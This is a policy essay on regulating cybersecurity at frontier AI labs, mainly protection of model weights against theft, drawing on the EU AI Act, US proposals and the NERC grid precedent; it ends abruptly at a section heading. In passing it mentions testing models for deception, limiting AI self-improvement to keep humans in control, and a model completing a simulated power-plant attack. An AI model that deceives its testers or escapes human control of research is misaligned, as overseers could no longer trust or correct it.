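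The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the models and the buildings that house them. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can show that they comply. Those that sign it must name the attackers their defences are meant to stop, including insiders and hackers who don't work for a state, and adopt measures to match. This requirement is closer to a design-basis threat than anything in the CIP standards, although each company describes its own attacker. Signatories must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide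 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

US President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security on 2 June 2026. It is voluntary for the labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the order incremental progress, according to Coin Insider.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that it leaves room for later federal legislation. Reuters reported in December that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are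 due by 31 January 2027.

An enforceable standard needs a legal duty, precise requirements, outside inspection and penalties for violations. No current arrangement has strong versions of all four.

| Arrangement | Legal duty | Precise security text | Outside inspection | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Only as precise as the lab's own framework | No routine audits | Up to $1 million per violation |
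| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same | A new state office, but no set security audits | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, though signing the code is optional | Partly, in the code | The Commission can investigate | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| June 2026 order | No | No binding requirements | Only if the lab agrees | None |
| September 2026 accord | No | Minimum standards due in January | Auditors the labs hire | None in law |

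The EU comes closest to binding security rules for AI labs. The accord could soon provide a clearer text and some outside inspection. Both would be useful even without fines, because a later law could adopt them. But the accord's standards may concentrate on how models behave, and an auditor who checks that a lab tests its models for dangerous abilities may never check who can copy those models.

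### RAND's comparison of eight regimes

The most detailed proposals for binding rules come from Mitch and colleagues, whose 2025 study for RAND includes the CIP standards as a case. They say they compared seven American security regimes but list eight, covering chemicals, electricity, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, cloud services and two kinds of defence contracting. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

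The cases show what happens when a regime's institution, requirements, verification or enforcement is weak. Weak verification is the clearest example. The Defense Department once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors checked a sample and found contractors that lacked multifactor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. The department has since required many contractors to bring in independent assessors.

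Institutions can also run short of staff. The office that enforces the health-records law lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while complaints and data breaches rose sharply. The federal programme that approves cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies used services it had not approved. A regime can lose its legal basis, as the chemical-plant programme did when Congress let its authority expire in 2023. The government can no longer enforce that programme's rules.

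These cases support the claim that weak inspection leads to weak compliance, but they provide much less evidence about security itself. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little public data to tell which regimes protected companies best. They also spoke to few current employees of AI labs, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

The study sets out four options without choosing between them:

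| Option | Who would run it | Who would be covered | Strongest sanction | RAND's rating for security | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | A new institute in the Commerce Department | All developers above set thresholds | Fines and a halt to training | High | Heavy |
| SecureAI | The federal cloud-approval programme | Labs that sell to federal agencies | Loss of approval | Medium | Medium |
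| FASSO | An industry consortium | Labs that join | Loss of certification, made public | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation | Agencies and labs together | Willing labs | None | Low | Light |

SecureAI could start without a new law, because the White House budget office could write the policy and federal buyers could include it in their contracts. A lab would hire an accredited assessor, submit a security plan and receive an approval lasting perhaps two years. Models that handle Top Secret data would need security equivalent to SL5, RAND's highest level, which is stricter than anything SAFE-AI would require. RAND still rates SecureAI below SAFE-AI for security, because a lab could avoid the rules by not selling to the government. It might also be a while before any model qualifies for the top tier, as RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5.

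Under FASSO, labs would write the standards together, submit to outside audits and appear in a public register of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would agree to accept FASSO's rulings. But a strict standard could drive members away. Under the fourth option, voluntary cooperation, the government would help labs with particular problems, for example by sharing intelligence, vetting staff or testing their defences. This could begin fastest, without antagonizing anyone, but the labs with the worst security could decline the help.

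Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers believe AI could become. If policymakers expect catastrophic harm from a stolen model, the heavier burden of SAFE-AI may be worth it.

### How SAFE-AI would work

SAFE-AI would need an act of Congress to turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now evaluates models with the labs' consent, into a regulator. A five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would decide the most important policy and enforcement questions. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations.

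A developer would register its models and report how much computing power it used to train them. That figure would determine its tier:

- Tier 1, above 10^26 operations: fixed security controls, plus outcome-based standards aimed at state-level attackers. The lab would face regular audits, government break-in tests and continuous reporting.
- Tier 2, from 10^23 to 10^26 operations: fixed controls and a yearly audit.
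- Tier 3, below 10^23 operations: registration, fixed controls and self-certification.

The fixed controls would roughly match RAND's SL3, and the outcome-based standards would aim for SL3 to SL4. One of the study's examples would require a lab to prevent sophisticated state hackers from reaching, copying or altering model weights. The lab could choose its own methods, but the regulator would have to approve its security plan.

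A rule like that is hard to audit from documents, so the break-in tests are very important. Teams from the National Security Agency (NSA) or CISA would attack the lab's systems as a foreign state might, then report their findings to the regulator. No CIP standard provides for anything similar. A successful break-in would give the regulator much better evidence that a lab falls short of the standard than a missing form would. The tests still couldn't prove that a lab meets the standard, because if one team fails to get in within three weeks, a different team or a longer attempt might succeed.

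A lab that discovered someone had copied data from a server holding model weights would have 72 hours to notify the regulator. The regulator would then investigate and could issue a corrective action plan, which might give the lab 30 days to fix a critical failure or 90 days to fix a moderate one, with monthly meetings to check progress. The lab would report less serious incidents, such as failed intrusions, quarterly. Lab employees could report violations confidentially, and the law would forbid retaliation.

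The regulator would fine a lab mainly after it failed to carry out its plan. The study suggests $100,000 to $500,000 for a moderate violation, such as late reporting, and up to $10 million for repeated failures to put core controls in place. For a critical violation, the fine would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, about three times the daily maximum for a grid violation. The regulator could also publish the lab's name and temporarily stop it from training or releasing frontier models.

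A footnote suggests capping a lab's total fines at a share of its annual revenue, for example 2 per cent, which would weaken the fines considerably. A lab with revenue of $50 billion would have a cap of $1 billion, and fines for a critical violation would take 198 days to reach it. A lab with revenue of $500 million would have a cap of $10 million, so the initial fine would use it up and the daily penalties would add nothing. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales would owe nothing. It would be better to base the cap on a share of the lab's training spending.

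The power to halt training would bind all three of these labs. It might be the strongest deterrent in the plan, because a lab racing its rivals may care more about losing a month than $10 million. But a regulator would probably hesitate to impose such a severe sanction on a leading American lab over security failures that had not yet led to a theft, and the lab would know this.

### The trouble with a threshold of 10^26

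Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Individually, they would fall into SAFE-AI's middle tier, which does not include the standards aimed at state hackers or the government break-in tests.

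A common approximation shows how this can happen. The number of operations in basic training is about

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the numbers in the model) used to process each token, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Many current models have a large number of parameters but use only some of them for each token. A model with 2 trillion parameters might use 100 billion at a time. If its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the total would be 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25. That is less than a quarter of the threshold.

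Better training methods make the problem worse every year. If they cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. The newer model would be just as dangerous if stolen, but two tiers of law might treat it differently from its predecessor. Developers can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which gives it much of the larger model's ability for far less computing power.

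How much this matters depends on whether the rules apply to a lab or to each model. Mitch and colleagues write about assigning labs to tiers. If a single run above 10^26 puts a whole lab in Tier 1, that lab must protect everything to the higher standard. An efficient newcomer whose runs all stay below that threshold would still avoid Tier 1. If the rules apply to each model, most of Anthropic's recent models would be in Tier 2.

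The bottom of the scale has the opposite fault. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so even it would fall in Tier 2 and need a yearly audit. Below that tier, a university group with a small general-purpose model might have to register it and certify its security. A regulator with limited staff could spend much of its time on models that nobody is likely to steal.

The thresholds in SAFE-AI are illustrative, and its board could change them. But SB 53, which is existing law, also uses a threshold of 10^26 and has the same problem. California treats a company as a frontier developer once it has trained one model above that threshold, which reduces the problem for established labs. The law also requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions each year from 2027. The EU's lower threshold would cover the model with 2 trillion parameters, and the Commission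 can add capable models that fall below it.

A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but a lab can measure abilities only once there is a model to test, and by then someone may have already copied the weights. A lab can estimate the number of operations before a training run starts, so under a threshold based on computing power it knows in advance which protections it will need. Rules could combine the two, using computing power to decide which runs need protection from the first day and ability tests to add any efficient models that the first measure missed.

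### Hassabis's industry body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an ability-based threshold in July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he calls for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of the money, the federal government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

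FINRA was formed in 2007 by a merger that included the National Association of Securities Dealers, which NERC's leaders had used as a model in the 1990s. Hassabis doesn't mention NERC, but his design is similar and draws on the same source. In finance, this design carries a strong sanction, because a firm that FINRA expels generally can't deal with the public as a broker.

The standards body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them as AI improves. A model that scored high enough would count as frontier-class, and its developer as a frontier lab. At first, labs would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also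 coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the risks became serious enough.

The plan gives much less attention to theft. Frontier labs would be "encouraged" to adopt good practices, including strong internal cybersecurity and the vetting of key staff. Hassabis proposes to make the model tests mandatory but does not propose the same for these practices. A lab could therefore pass every test and release its model on schedule even if a competent spy could copy the weights.

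The timing also limits how much the review could improve security. If a lab finishes training in March and plans a release in September, the body might first see the model in August. By then, a thief would have had five months to steal it. Testing could add to the risk if outside testers needed copies of the weights, since each copy is another target. Testers can avoid this by working through the lab's own systems, though some examinations need deeper access.

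The body could take on lab security without changing its basic structure, by writing security standards and sending inspectors between releases. It would need different staff for this work than for testing models for dangerous knowledge. Hassabis expects the body to develop its first tests in consultation with the labs and later create its own, so that labs can't train their models to pass. The body might need the labs' help with security standards for longer, because outsiders don't know how the labs' systems are built.

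In July, the White House seemed interested. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis called the administration's reaction "very positive" and wanted the body running before the end of the year. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report, published three days after Hassabis's plan, that officials were reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. The accord that companies signed in September is looser, with each company hiring its own auditors.

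### Amodei's plan for a federal regulator

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's proposal for a body like FINRA with Amodei's preference for a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from the start. Both men would apply the rules only to a small class of the most powerful models, and both want the United States to set the terms.

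Amodei set out this idea in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. His proposal would require outside audits of models above a computing threshold for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Coin Insider reports that he also called for prompt reporting of safety incidents and strict protection of model weights. This is the clearest demand for weight security among the executives' proposals, though a law would still have to define "strict".

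Amodei's next plan, in November, was mostly about the pace of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases it on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the labs, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and government control over the pace of the frontier. Weight security is not one of the five. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. That argument depends on security, since slowing an American lab gives foreign spies more time to steal what it has built.

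The embedded evaluators would have access like an employee's, and over months in a lab they could notice security problems that a yearly audit would miss, such as shared passwords, or engineers who copy weights to an unapproved server to save time. Anthropic has already started working with some embedded evaluators. Whether they catch such problems would depend on their instructions, because people hired to study a model's behaviour may not think to check who can download it. They would also be additional insiders, and a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit one. A law that puts evaluators in labs should therefore require the same vetting for them as for staff who work with the weights.

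The speed limit would make AI systems wait before they help build their successors. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. The delay is meant to keep people in control of AI research, but it could also give a lab time to secure a new model before using it widely.

Congress may now be more receptive to such proposals, though the White House may still resist. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers from January and that their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation.

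### The case against mandates

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's plan outside his own company. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. A large lab can afford lawyers, auditors and a big security team, but a new competitor may not, so rules that look like a burden can protect the companies that ask for them.

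Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict standards could keep small companies out of the market and slow even the large ones, helping foreign competitors that face lighter rules. Small defence contractors already say that security requirements discourage them from bidding for government work. The government might also lack the expertise to keep its standards up to date, and labs might do the minimum that an inspector would accept.

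Another objection is that nobody has shown that the danger is large enough to justify binding rules. Regulators of nuclear plants and electricity grids could point to accidents and blackouts. Mitch and colleagues note that there is little comparable evidence that a security failure at an AI lab has seriously harmed the public. On this view, Congress would be imposing definite burdens to prevent a speculative harm.

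In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that any bill has to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Londono sees this as a chance for a modest law that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation.

These objections are strongest against rules that decide which models a lab may build or sell. A rule that only required labs to guard their weights would leave both choices to the company, though it would still slow the work down, since researchers would wait longer for access and could not use some convenient tools. But foreign competition is also a reason to require security, because a rival that steals a model gets years of American research for the cost of a hacking operation. The cost to small companies is a good reason to limit the strictest rules to labs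 whose models are worth a state's effort to steal. The objection that no disaster has happened yet is harder to answer. A stolen model could be misused for a long time before anyone traced the harm to the theft, so waiting for clear evidence might mean waiting too long, but the same reasoning could justify almost any precaution.

### Data centres on NERC's register

NERC has begun to apply its existing powers to the data centres that house AI. Section 215 covers "users" of the bulk power system as well as owners and operators, but NERC had almost always registered companies that own or run generation or transmission. In April 2026 it proposed a new category, the computational load entity, for the companies behind large data centres.

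The April proposal applied only to sites with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment and a connected load of at least 20 megawatts. The version that passed the ballot raised the minimum connected load to 50 megawatts, which exempts a 40-megawatt AI data centre that the April version could have covered. The largest training sites can draw hundreds of megawatts, well above the new minimum.

NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024. In September 2025 it sent the industry an alert, and the replies showed that most companies lacked adequate procedures for the risks from computing loads. On 4 May 2026 it issued a stronger alert and a voluntary guideline that recommends security measures such as separated networks, controls on remote access and penetration tests. NERC promised to file its registration criteria and first binding standard by the end of 2026, and sent its proposal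 to FERC in November.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that had already urged FERC to link security to faster grid connections, thought this was too slow. IFP (2026) estimated in the spring that no binding duty on data centres would apply before 2028. The first standard also leaves out security and instead covers subjects such as data sharing, engineering studies and communication with grid operators. Only one commenter, the Texas grid operator ERCOT, raised critical infrastructure protection directly, and it suggested leaving that for a second phase.

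IFP's case starts from how quickly AI data centres can change their power use. An aluminium smelter changes its consumption slowly enough for grid operators to respond, but tens of thousands of AI chips can stop or start work together in a fraction of a second. Even an early, fairly small cluster could change its demand by tens of megawatts, and a site drawing a gigawatt could do far more. Data centre operators sometimes run pointless calculations to keep demand steady. An intruder who took over the software that manages the load could instead switch the load on and off to disturb the grid.

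AI may also make such intrusions easier. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with a simulated seven-step attack on a power plant's cooling tower. In March 2026, the best model completed an average of 1.4 steps. In May, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. IFP accepts that this doesn't prove the model could break into a well-defended plant, but expects other developers to match such abilities within months, well before NERC's standards could take effect.

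It therefore proposed a bargain. FERC was considering a faster route onto the grid for data centres that agree to cut their consumption when power is short. IFP wanted to limit that route to sites that secured the systems connected with the grid. They would have to:

- list these systems and separate them from office networks and AI computing;
- use multifactor authentication and control suppliers' remote access;
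- manage patches and changes to settings;
- tell the grid operator promptly about any incident that could affect their demand;
- protect their substations and backup power equipment;
- have an outsider confirm all this before they switch on, and periodically afterwards.

A data centre that didn't want to comply could use the ordinary queue. Developers would have a reason to accept the rules, since connecting to the grid months earlier may be worth more to them than the controls cost. But the rules would not cover any site willing to wait, even if an attack on it could do just as much damage. IFP therefore also asked FERC to order permanent CIP standards for data centres by the end of 2026. It conceded that such an order might look redundant because NERC was already working on the subject, but pointed to NERC's finding that most of the technology running the grid is outside the stricter CIP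 requirements. NERC's November proposal still postponed addressing security.

### Protecting the grid without protecting the weights

Even if FERC adopted all of IFP's conditions, they would do little to stop the theft of a model. A spy could steal an engineer's login and copy the weights out of a data centre over several weeks while the company followed every rule. The grid operator would have no reason to notice, because the site's demand for power would barely change, the cooling would keep running, and nobody would touch the substation.

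The conditions would help in some cases. Separating networks would make it harder for a thief to get from a poorly protected cooling system to the servers, and guards and locks at the substation might deter some intruders from the rest of the site. But IFP's list covers only systems that can affect the grid. It includes no limits on who can read or copy weights, checks on large transfers of data out of the building, or vetting of the researchers who work with the models.

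The rules would also apply to a different set of companies. Many labs rent computing power, so the company on NERC's register may be a cloud provider or a property developer that has never handled the model weights. The lab may keep copies at several sites, some abroad or below 50 megawatts. Its researchers may also reach the weights from an office that uses little electricity, which NERC would have no reason to register.

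## Whether the grid precedent carries over to AI labs

Since NERC's powers over data centres do little to protect model weights, the CIP standards matter to AI security mainly as a precedent: Congress made a private industry follow binding security rules, so it could do the same with AI labs. This argument has seven premises:

1. Companies spend too little on security when others bear much of the harm.
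2. There are known controls for a law to require.
3. Outsiders can check whether a company has put them in place.
4. Sanctions change what companies do.
5. The rules can keep pace with the technology and the attackers.
6. Companies can bear the cost.
7. The threat is similar enough for the same kind of defence to work.

If the first premise fails, there is little reason to have a mandate. The others mostly affect what kind of mandate would work.

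### 1. Companies underinvest when others bear the harm

A company that considers only its own losses will pay for a safeguard if

*r* × *L* > *c*

where *c* is the cost of the safeguard, *r* is how much it reduces the chance of a successful attack, and *L* is what an attack would cost the company. The public would want the company to pay whenever

*r* × (*L* + *H*) > *c*

where *H* is the harm to everyone else. Some safeguards pass the second test but fail the first, so they are worth having but no company will buy them. The Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), called this "rational underinvestment".

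On the grid, *H* is large because failures spread along the wires. Being connected to others can also weaken a company's reason to protect itself. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* gives the example of airlines, where each one's risk depends partly on how thorough the others are. Each may decide not to invest in security, even though all would be better off if they all did.

AI labs share no such network, and a thief who breaks into one lab is not much closer to the servers of another. But leading labs build models of similar ability, and a thief needs only one, so one lab's extra effort does little for the public unless the others match it. Suppose there are five labs, each with a 5 per cent chance of a theft in a given year. The chance that at least one lab's weights are stolen is about 23 per cent. If one lab cuts its risk to 1 per cent, the total falls only to 19 per cent. If all five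 do so, it falls to 5 per cent.

A good objection is that labs have much more to lose than utilities do. A blackout mostly hurts a utility's customers, but a theft of model weights takes the lab's own property. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft could put a developer's whole business at risk. Suppose a control costs $100 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft by two percentage points. A lab that would lose $6 billion from a theft avoids an average of $120 million a year in losses, so it will buy the control without a law.

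However, the lab's loss depends on who the thief is. A company that sold cheap access to a stolen model would take customers from the lab, but an intelligence agency that used the model to write hacking tools would not, and the lab might never find out about the theft. If that kind of theft costs the lab $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, the same control is worth $220 million to society but only $20 million to the lab, so the lab will not buy it.

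*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a paper published by the Bank of Canada, gives some further support for minimum standards. In its model, clients cannot see how much a firm spends on security, so firms spend too little. A minimum standard corrects this, as does a law that makes firms bear the cost of attacks on their clients. Liability would be harder to use against weight theft, because most victims would have no dealings with the lab and would struggle to trace the harm back to it.

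*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may spend too little on safety because the businesses do not pay it for the full benefit they receive. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes or theft. It is still relevant because its formula for how accident costs fall as safety training increases has the same form as one economists had already used for security breaches.

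AI labs' security practices are mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers have committed to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitments on security. Mitch and colleagues cite former lab employees who described a lax attitude to security, driven by the wish to move fast.

The premise therefore holds for labs, at least where the thief is a state, but the grid is not the best precedent for it. Mitch and colleagues separate industries with weak links, such as electricity and payment cards, from those where one company's failure could be catastrophic for outsiders, such as chemicals and nuclear power. Labs have more in common with chemical and nuclear plants.

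### 2. There are known controls to require

Firewalls, access controls and software patches were already familiar when FERC approved the first CIP standards, but engineers still had to learn which controls were safe to use in a substation.

Labs are in much the same position with ordinary attackers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), compares the most widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. Many of the existing controls still apply. A law could require labs to use a second login factor, vet their staff, patch promptly and limit who can read the model weights, without waiting for new research.

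FAI's main finding, though, is that the standards were not designed for AI training. Three of the gaps it identifies show why.

- **Internal traffic:** Ordinary data centres rely heavily on inspecting traffic that crosses a boundary. In a training cluster, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data with each other, and the network between them has no points where a security device could inspect it.
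- **Management systems:** Servers contain a small separate computer that lets administrators control them remotely. An intruder who takes over the system that manages these computers may be able to spread across the whole cluster.
- **Checkpoints:** During training, a lab regularly saves the model so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Each of these checkpoints is a portable copy of the model. A 90-day run that saves one every six hours produces 360 copies, unless the lab deletes some.

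Labs currently either treat their clusters as ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls. FAI suggests starting from the strictest set of controls in the NIST catalogue and writing a supplement, called an overlay, that explains what to change for AI.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the NIST catalogue listed about 1,000 cybersecurity controls and that AI developers had no equivalent. Since then, RAND's security levels and a first version of an SL5 standard have appeared. But a written standard does not show that anyone can meet it, and *AI Security Priorities* still lists protecting weights from the most capable attackers among the field's hardest problems.

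A law could deal with this by specifying the ordinary controls now and setting a required outcome for state-level attacks, as SAFE-AI would. But if no lab knows how to achieve that outcome, the regulator must either ignore violations or stop every lab from working. A timetable would be more realistic, with SL3 controls due first and harder targets following as labs and government testers learn what works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this order, finding that some improvements could come fairly quickly with coordinated effort, but that closing the gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings.

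The same report points out that labs lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. Utilities get some of this intelligence through the E-ISAC's CRISP programme. Labs would need something similar before a regulator could fairly blame them for missing a state's latest attack methods.

### 3. Outsiders can check compliance

According to Mitch and colleagues, regulators of health records at first relied mainly on organisations' own assessments, and when they began auditing a sample of organisations, they found that many of them lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department had the same experience with contractors that vouched for their own cybersecurity.

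Independent inspection should be easier for AI labs than for utilities in one respect, because there are far fewer labs. NERC's register lists more than 1,800 companies. A regulator with 60 inspectors could assign ten to each of six labs, but on the grid each inspector would have to cover about 30 companies. Lab inspectors could stay for months and learn how the systems work, instead of sampling records every few years.

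Finding the inspectors may be harder. They would need to understand both AI clusters and the methods of foreign intelligence services, and the labs also want to hire people with those skills. The grid has had a similar problem for years. Most participants in Sahin and colleagues' interviews thought some CIP auditors knew too little about control systems. Poor checks can also make companies look more secure than they are. Mitch and colleagues cite tests of the scanning tools used to certify payment-card security. Some of the tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

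Even the best auditors could not examine activity that no device logged, and FAI warns that some monitoring methods may not work at the data speeds inside a training cluster. Until manufacturers build monitoring into the equipment, inspectors would have to rely more on access controls and break-in tests.

Utilities cannot choose their auditors because the regional entity sends its own staff. Under the September accord, however, AI labs hire their own auditors, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). An auditing firm with only six possible clients has a strong reason not to upset any of them. A lab regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors itself.

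Government hackers could do some of the testing. Suppose each lab needs two break-in tests a year, and each test takes a team eight weeks. Six labs would need 96 team-weeks, or about two full-time teams. The same schedule for 1,800 grid companies would take about 600 teams. Serious testing is feasible with so few companies, so this premise may be stronger for labs than for the grid.

### 4. Sanctions change what companies do

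Utilities go to great lengths to avoid fines. In *The Biggest Problem with NERC CIP* (2017), Alrich, a consultant, wrote that few would passively accept a penalty even if it cost them no money, because it could damage their reputation and affect their rate cases, in which they ask state regulators to approve their prices.

Labs do not need anyone's approval for their prices, so a fine would have to deter them mainly through its size. Fortune reported in November, based on a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The quarter had 92 days, or 2,208 hours:

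$17 billion ÷ 2,208 hours ≈ $7.7 million an hour

$10 million ÷ $7.7 million an hour ≈ 1.3 hours

A $10 million fine would therefore equal about 78 minutes of revenue. Duke Energy agreed to pay that amount in 2019, when it equaled about three and a half hours of its revenue.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year. SAFE-AI's penalty of $5 million for each day of a critical violation would equal about 39 minutes of that revenue. RAND's illustrative cap of 2 per cent would be $1.36 billion, or about one week's revenue.

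But a lab would find it harder to pay than its revenue suggests. Fortune also reported that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, and a fine at the cap would be more than twice that. A fine that large would be enough to deter a lab that could save $200 million by leaving out a control and had a 50 per cent chance of being caught, but a $10 million fine would be far too small.

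The power to suspend training has no close equivalent on the grid. A regulator can't realistically order a large utility to stop operating, because that could cause the blackout the rules are meant to prevent. A lab can stop training a new model while its customers keep using the old one.

A regulator reluctant to halt all of a lab's training could start by suspending only the cluster that failed a break-in test, or by forbidding the lab to copy weights to a new site until it had fixed the fault. A lab is more likely to believe the regulator will impose a penalty if doing so wouldn't stop the whole company.

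Sanctions can also push companies towards the wrong work. Alrich describes a utility that ranks threats by the damage they could do and puts phishing first. Once the utility can be fined for violating any of dozens of CIP requirements, it puts all of those ahead of phishing, which falls to about 44th. He admits this is a simplification, since many companies budget separately for compliance and other security, but he expects someone at the top to trade one off against the other.

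The same distortion could do more damage at a lab, because the controls that are easiest to write into a standard are the least likely to stop a state attacker. A regulator could limit the distortion by reserving the heaviest penalties for labs that hide a theft or fail to fix a vulnerability after testers have found it.

### 5. The rules can keep pace

FERC approved the standard for monitoring inside grid networks 29 months after ordering it, and the first companies must comply five years and nine months after the order. By comparison, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 seven months after announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. At that rate, a lab could release four new models between the order and the approval, and nearly ten before anyone had to comply.

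Attackers are improving quickly as well. IFP's *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* puts the doubling time of AI's offensive cyber abilities at about five months, which would mean a 56-fold increase over 29 months. A rule based on what attackers could do when drafting began would then be badly out of date, even though a 56-fold increase in measured ability does not make attacks 56 times as dangerous. IFP also reports that NERC's January 2026 review of the CIP standards found that conditions in the industry had changed faster than the standards.

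The time between model releases is an imperfect guide to how quickly security rules go out of date. A new model's weights are still a file of numbers, so a rule about who may copy the file can stay the same. Specific provisions, such as a list of approved equipment or a threshold of 10^26 operations, go out of date sooner than rules that set an outcome. NERC is moving toward outcome-based rules with its proposed 100-series.

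NERC can also develop standards faster when it chooses to, as it did for data centres, though it saved time partly by leaving out security.

A lab regulator would need to be able to issue temporary rules within weeks, perhaps lasting a year while it consulted on permanent ones. NERC did something similar in August 2003, when it adopted a temporary cybersecurity standard. Rules written quickly will contain more mistakes. On the grid, a bad rule could interfere with equipment that keeps the power on, which justifies long consultation. A bad rule at a lab would more often delay research or interrupt a service. Labs can therefore tolerate faster rule-making than utilities can, although Congress would have to give the regulator more power than FERC has over the CIP standards.

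### 6. Companies can bear the cost

Utilities with regulated prices can often pass reasonable security costs on to their customers without losing business, because most households cannot switch to a different local network. But some power producers on NERC's register sell in competitive markets and cannot simply pass on their costs.

Alrich put total spending on versions 5 and 6 of the CIP standards well into the billions of dollars by early 2017. He had heard estimates that about half of it went on paperwork that added nothing to security, though he called any such figure very subjective.

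Labs have no captive customers, and no regulator guarantees that they can recover their costs. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level increases investment in safety, but strict rules also reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI or drive the supplier out of the market. If every American lab had to follow the same rules, none would lose customers to a less careful American rival, though they could still lose them to foreign labs the rules did not cover.

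The largest labs can probably afford the expense. A security programme costing $1 billion a year would take about 1.5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Delays could be a greater burden. If the controls slowed research by 5 per cent, a lab would lose about 11 days over a seven-month development cycle.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the chance of theft. IFP estimates that Chinese models are, on average, a few months behind the leading American ones. If the lead is four months and a theft would wipe it out, the controls protect more of the lead than they cost when they reduce the chance of theft in each cycle by more than

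0.35 ÷ 4 ≈ 9 percentage points

If the chance of theft in each cycle is only 10 per cent, almost no set of controls would be good enough to pass this test. If it is 40 per cent, the controls would need to prevent only about a quarter of thefts. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but a successful spy would try to leave no trace. The calculation counts only the lead over competitors, so adding the harm a thief could do with the model makes the case for controls stronger.

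Federal contracts could help AI labs recover the cost of security, as regulated electricity prices do for utilities. An agency that requires a high level of security can agree to pay a price that covers it, although this helps only labs that sell to the government.

### 7. The threat is alike

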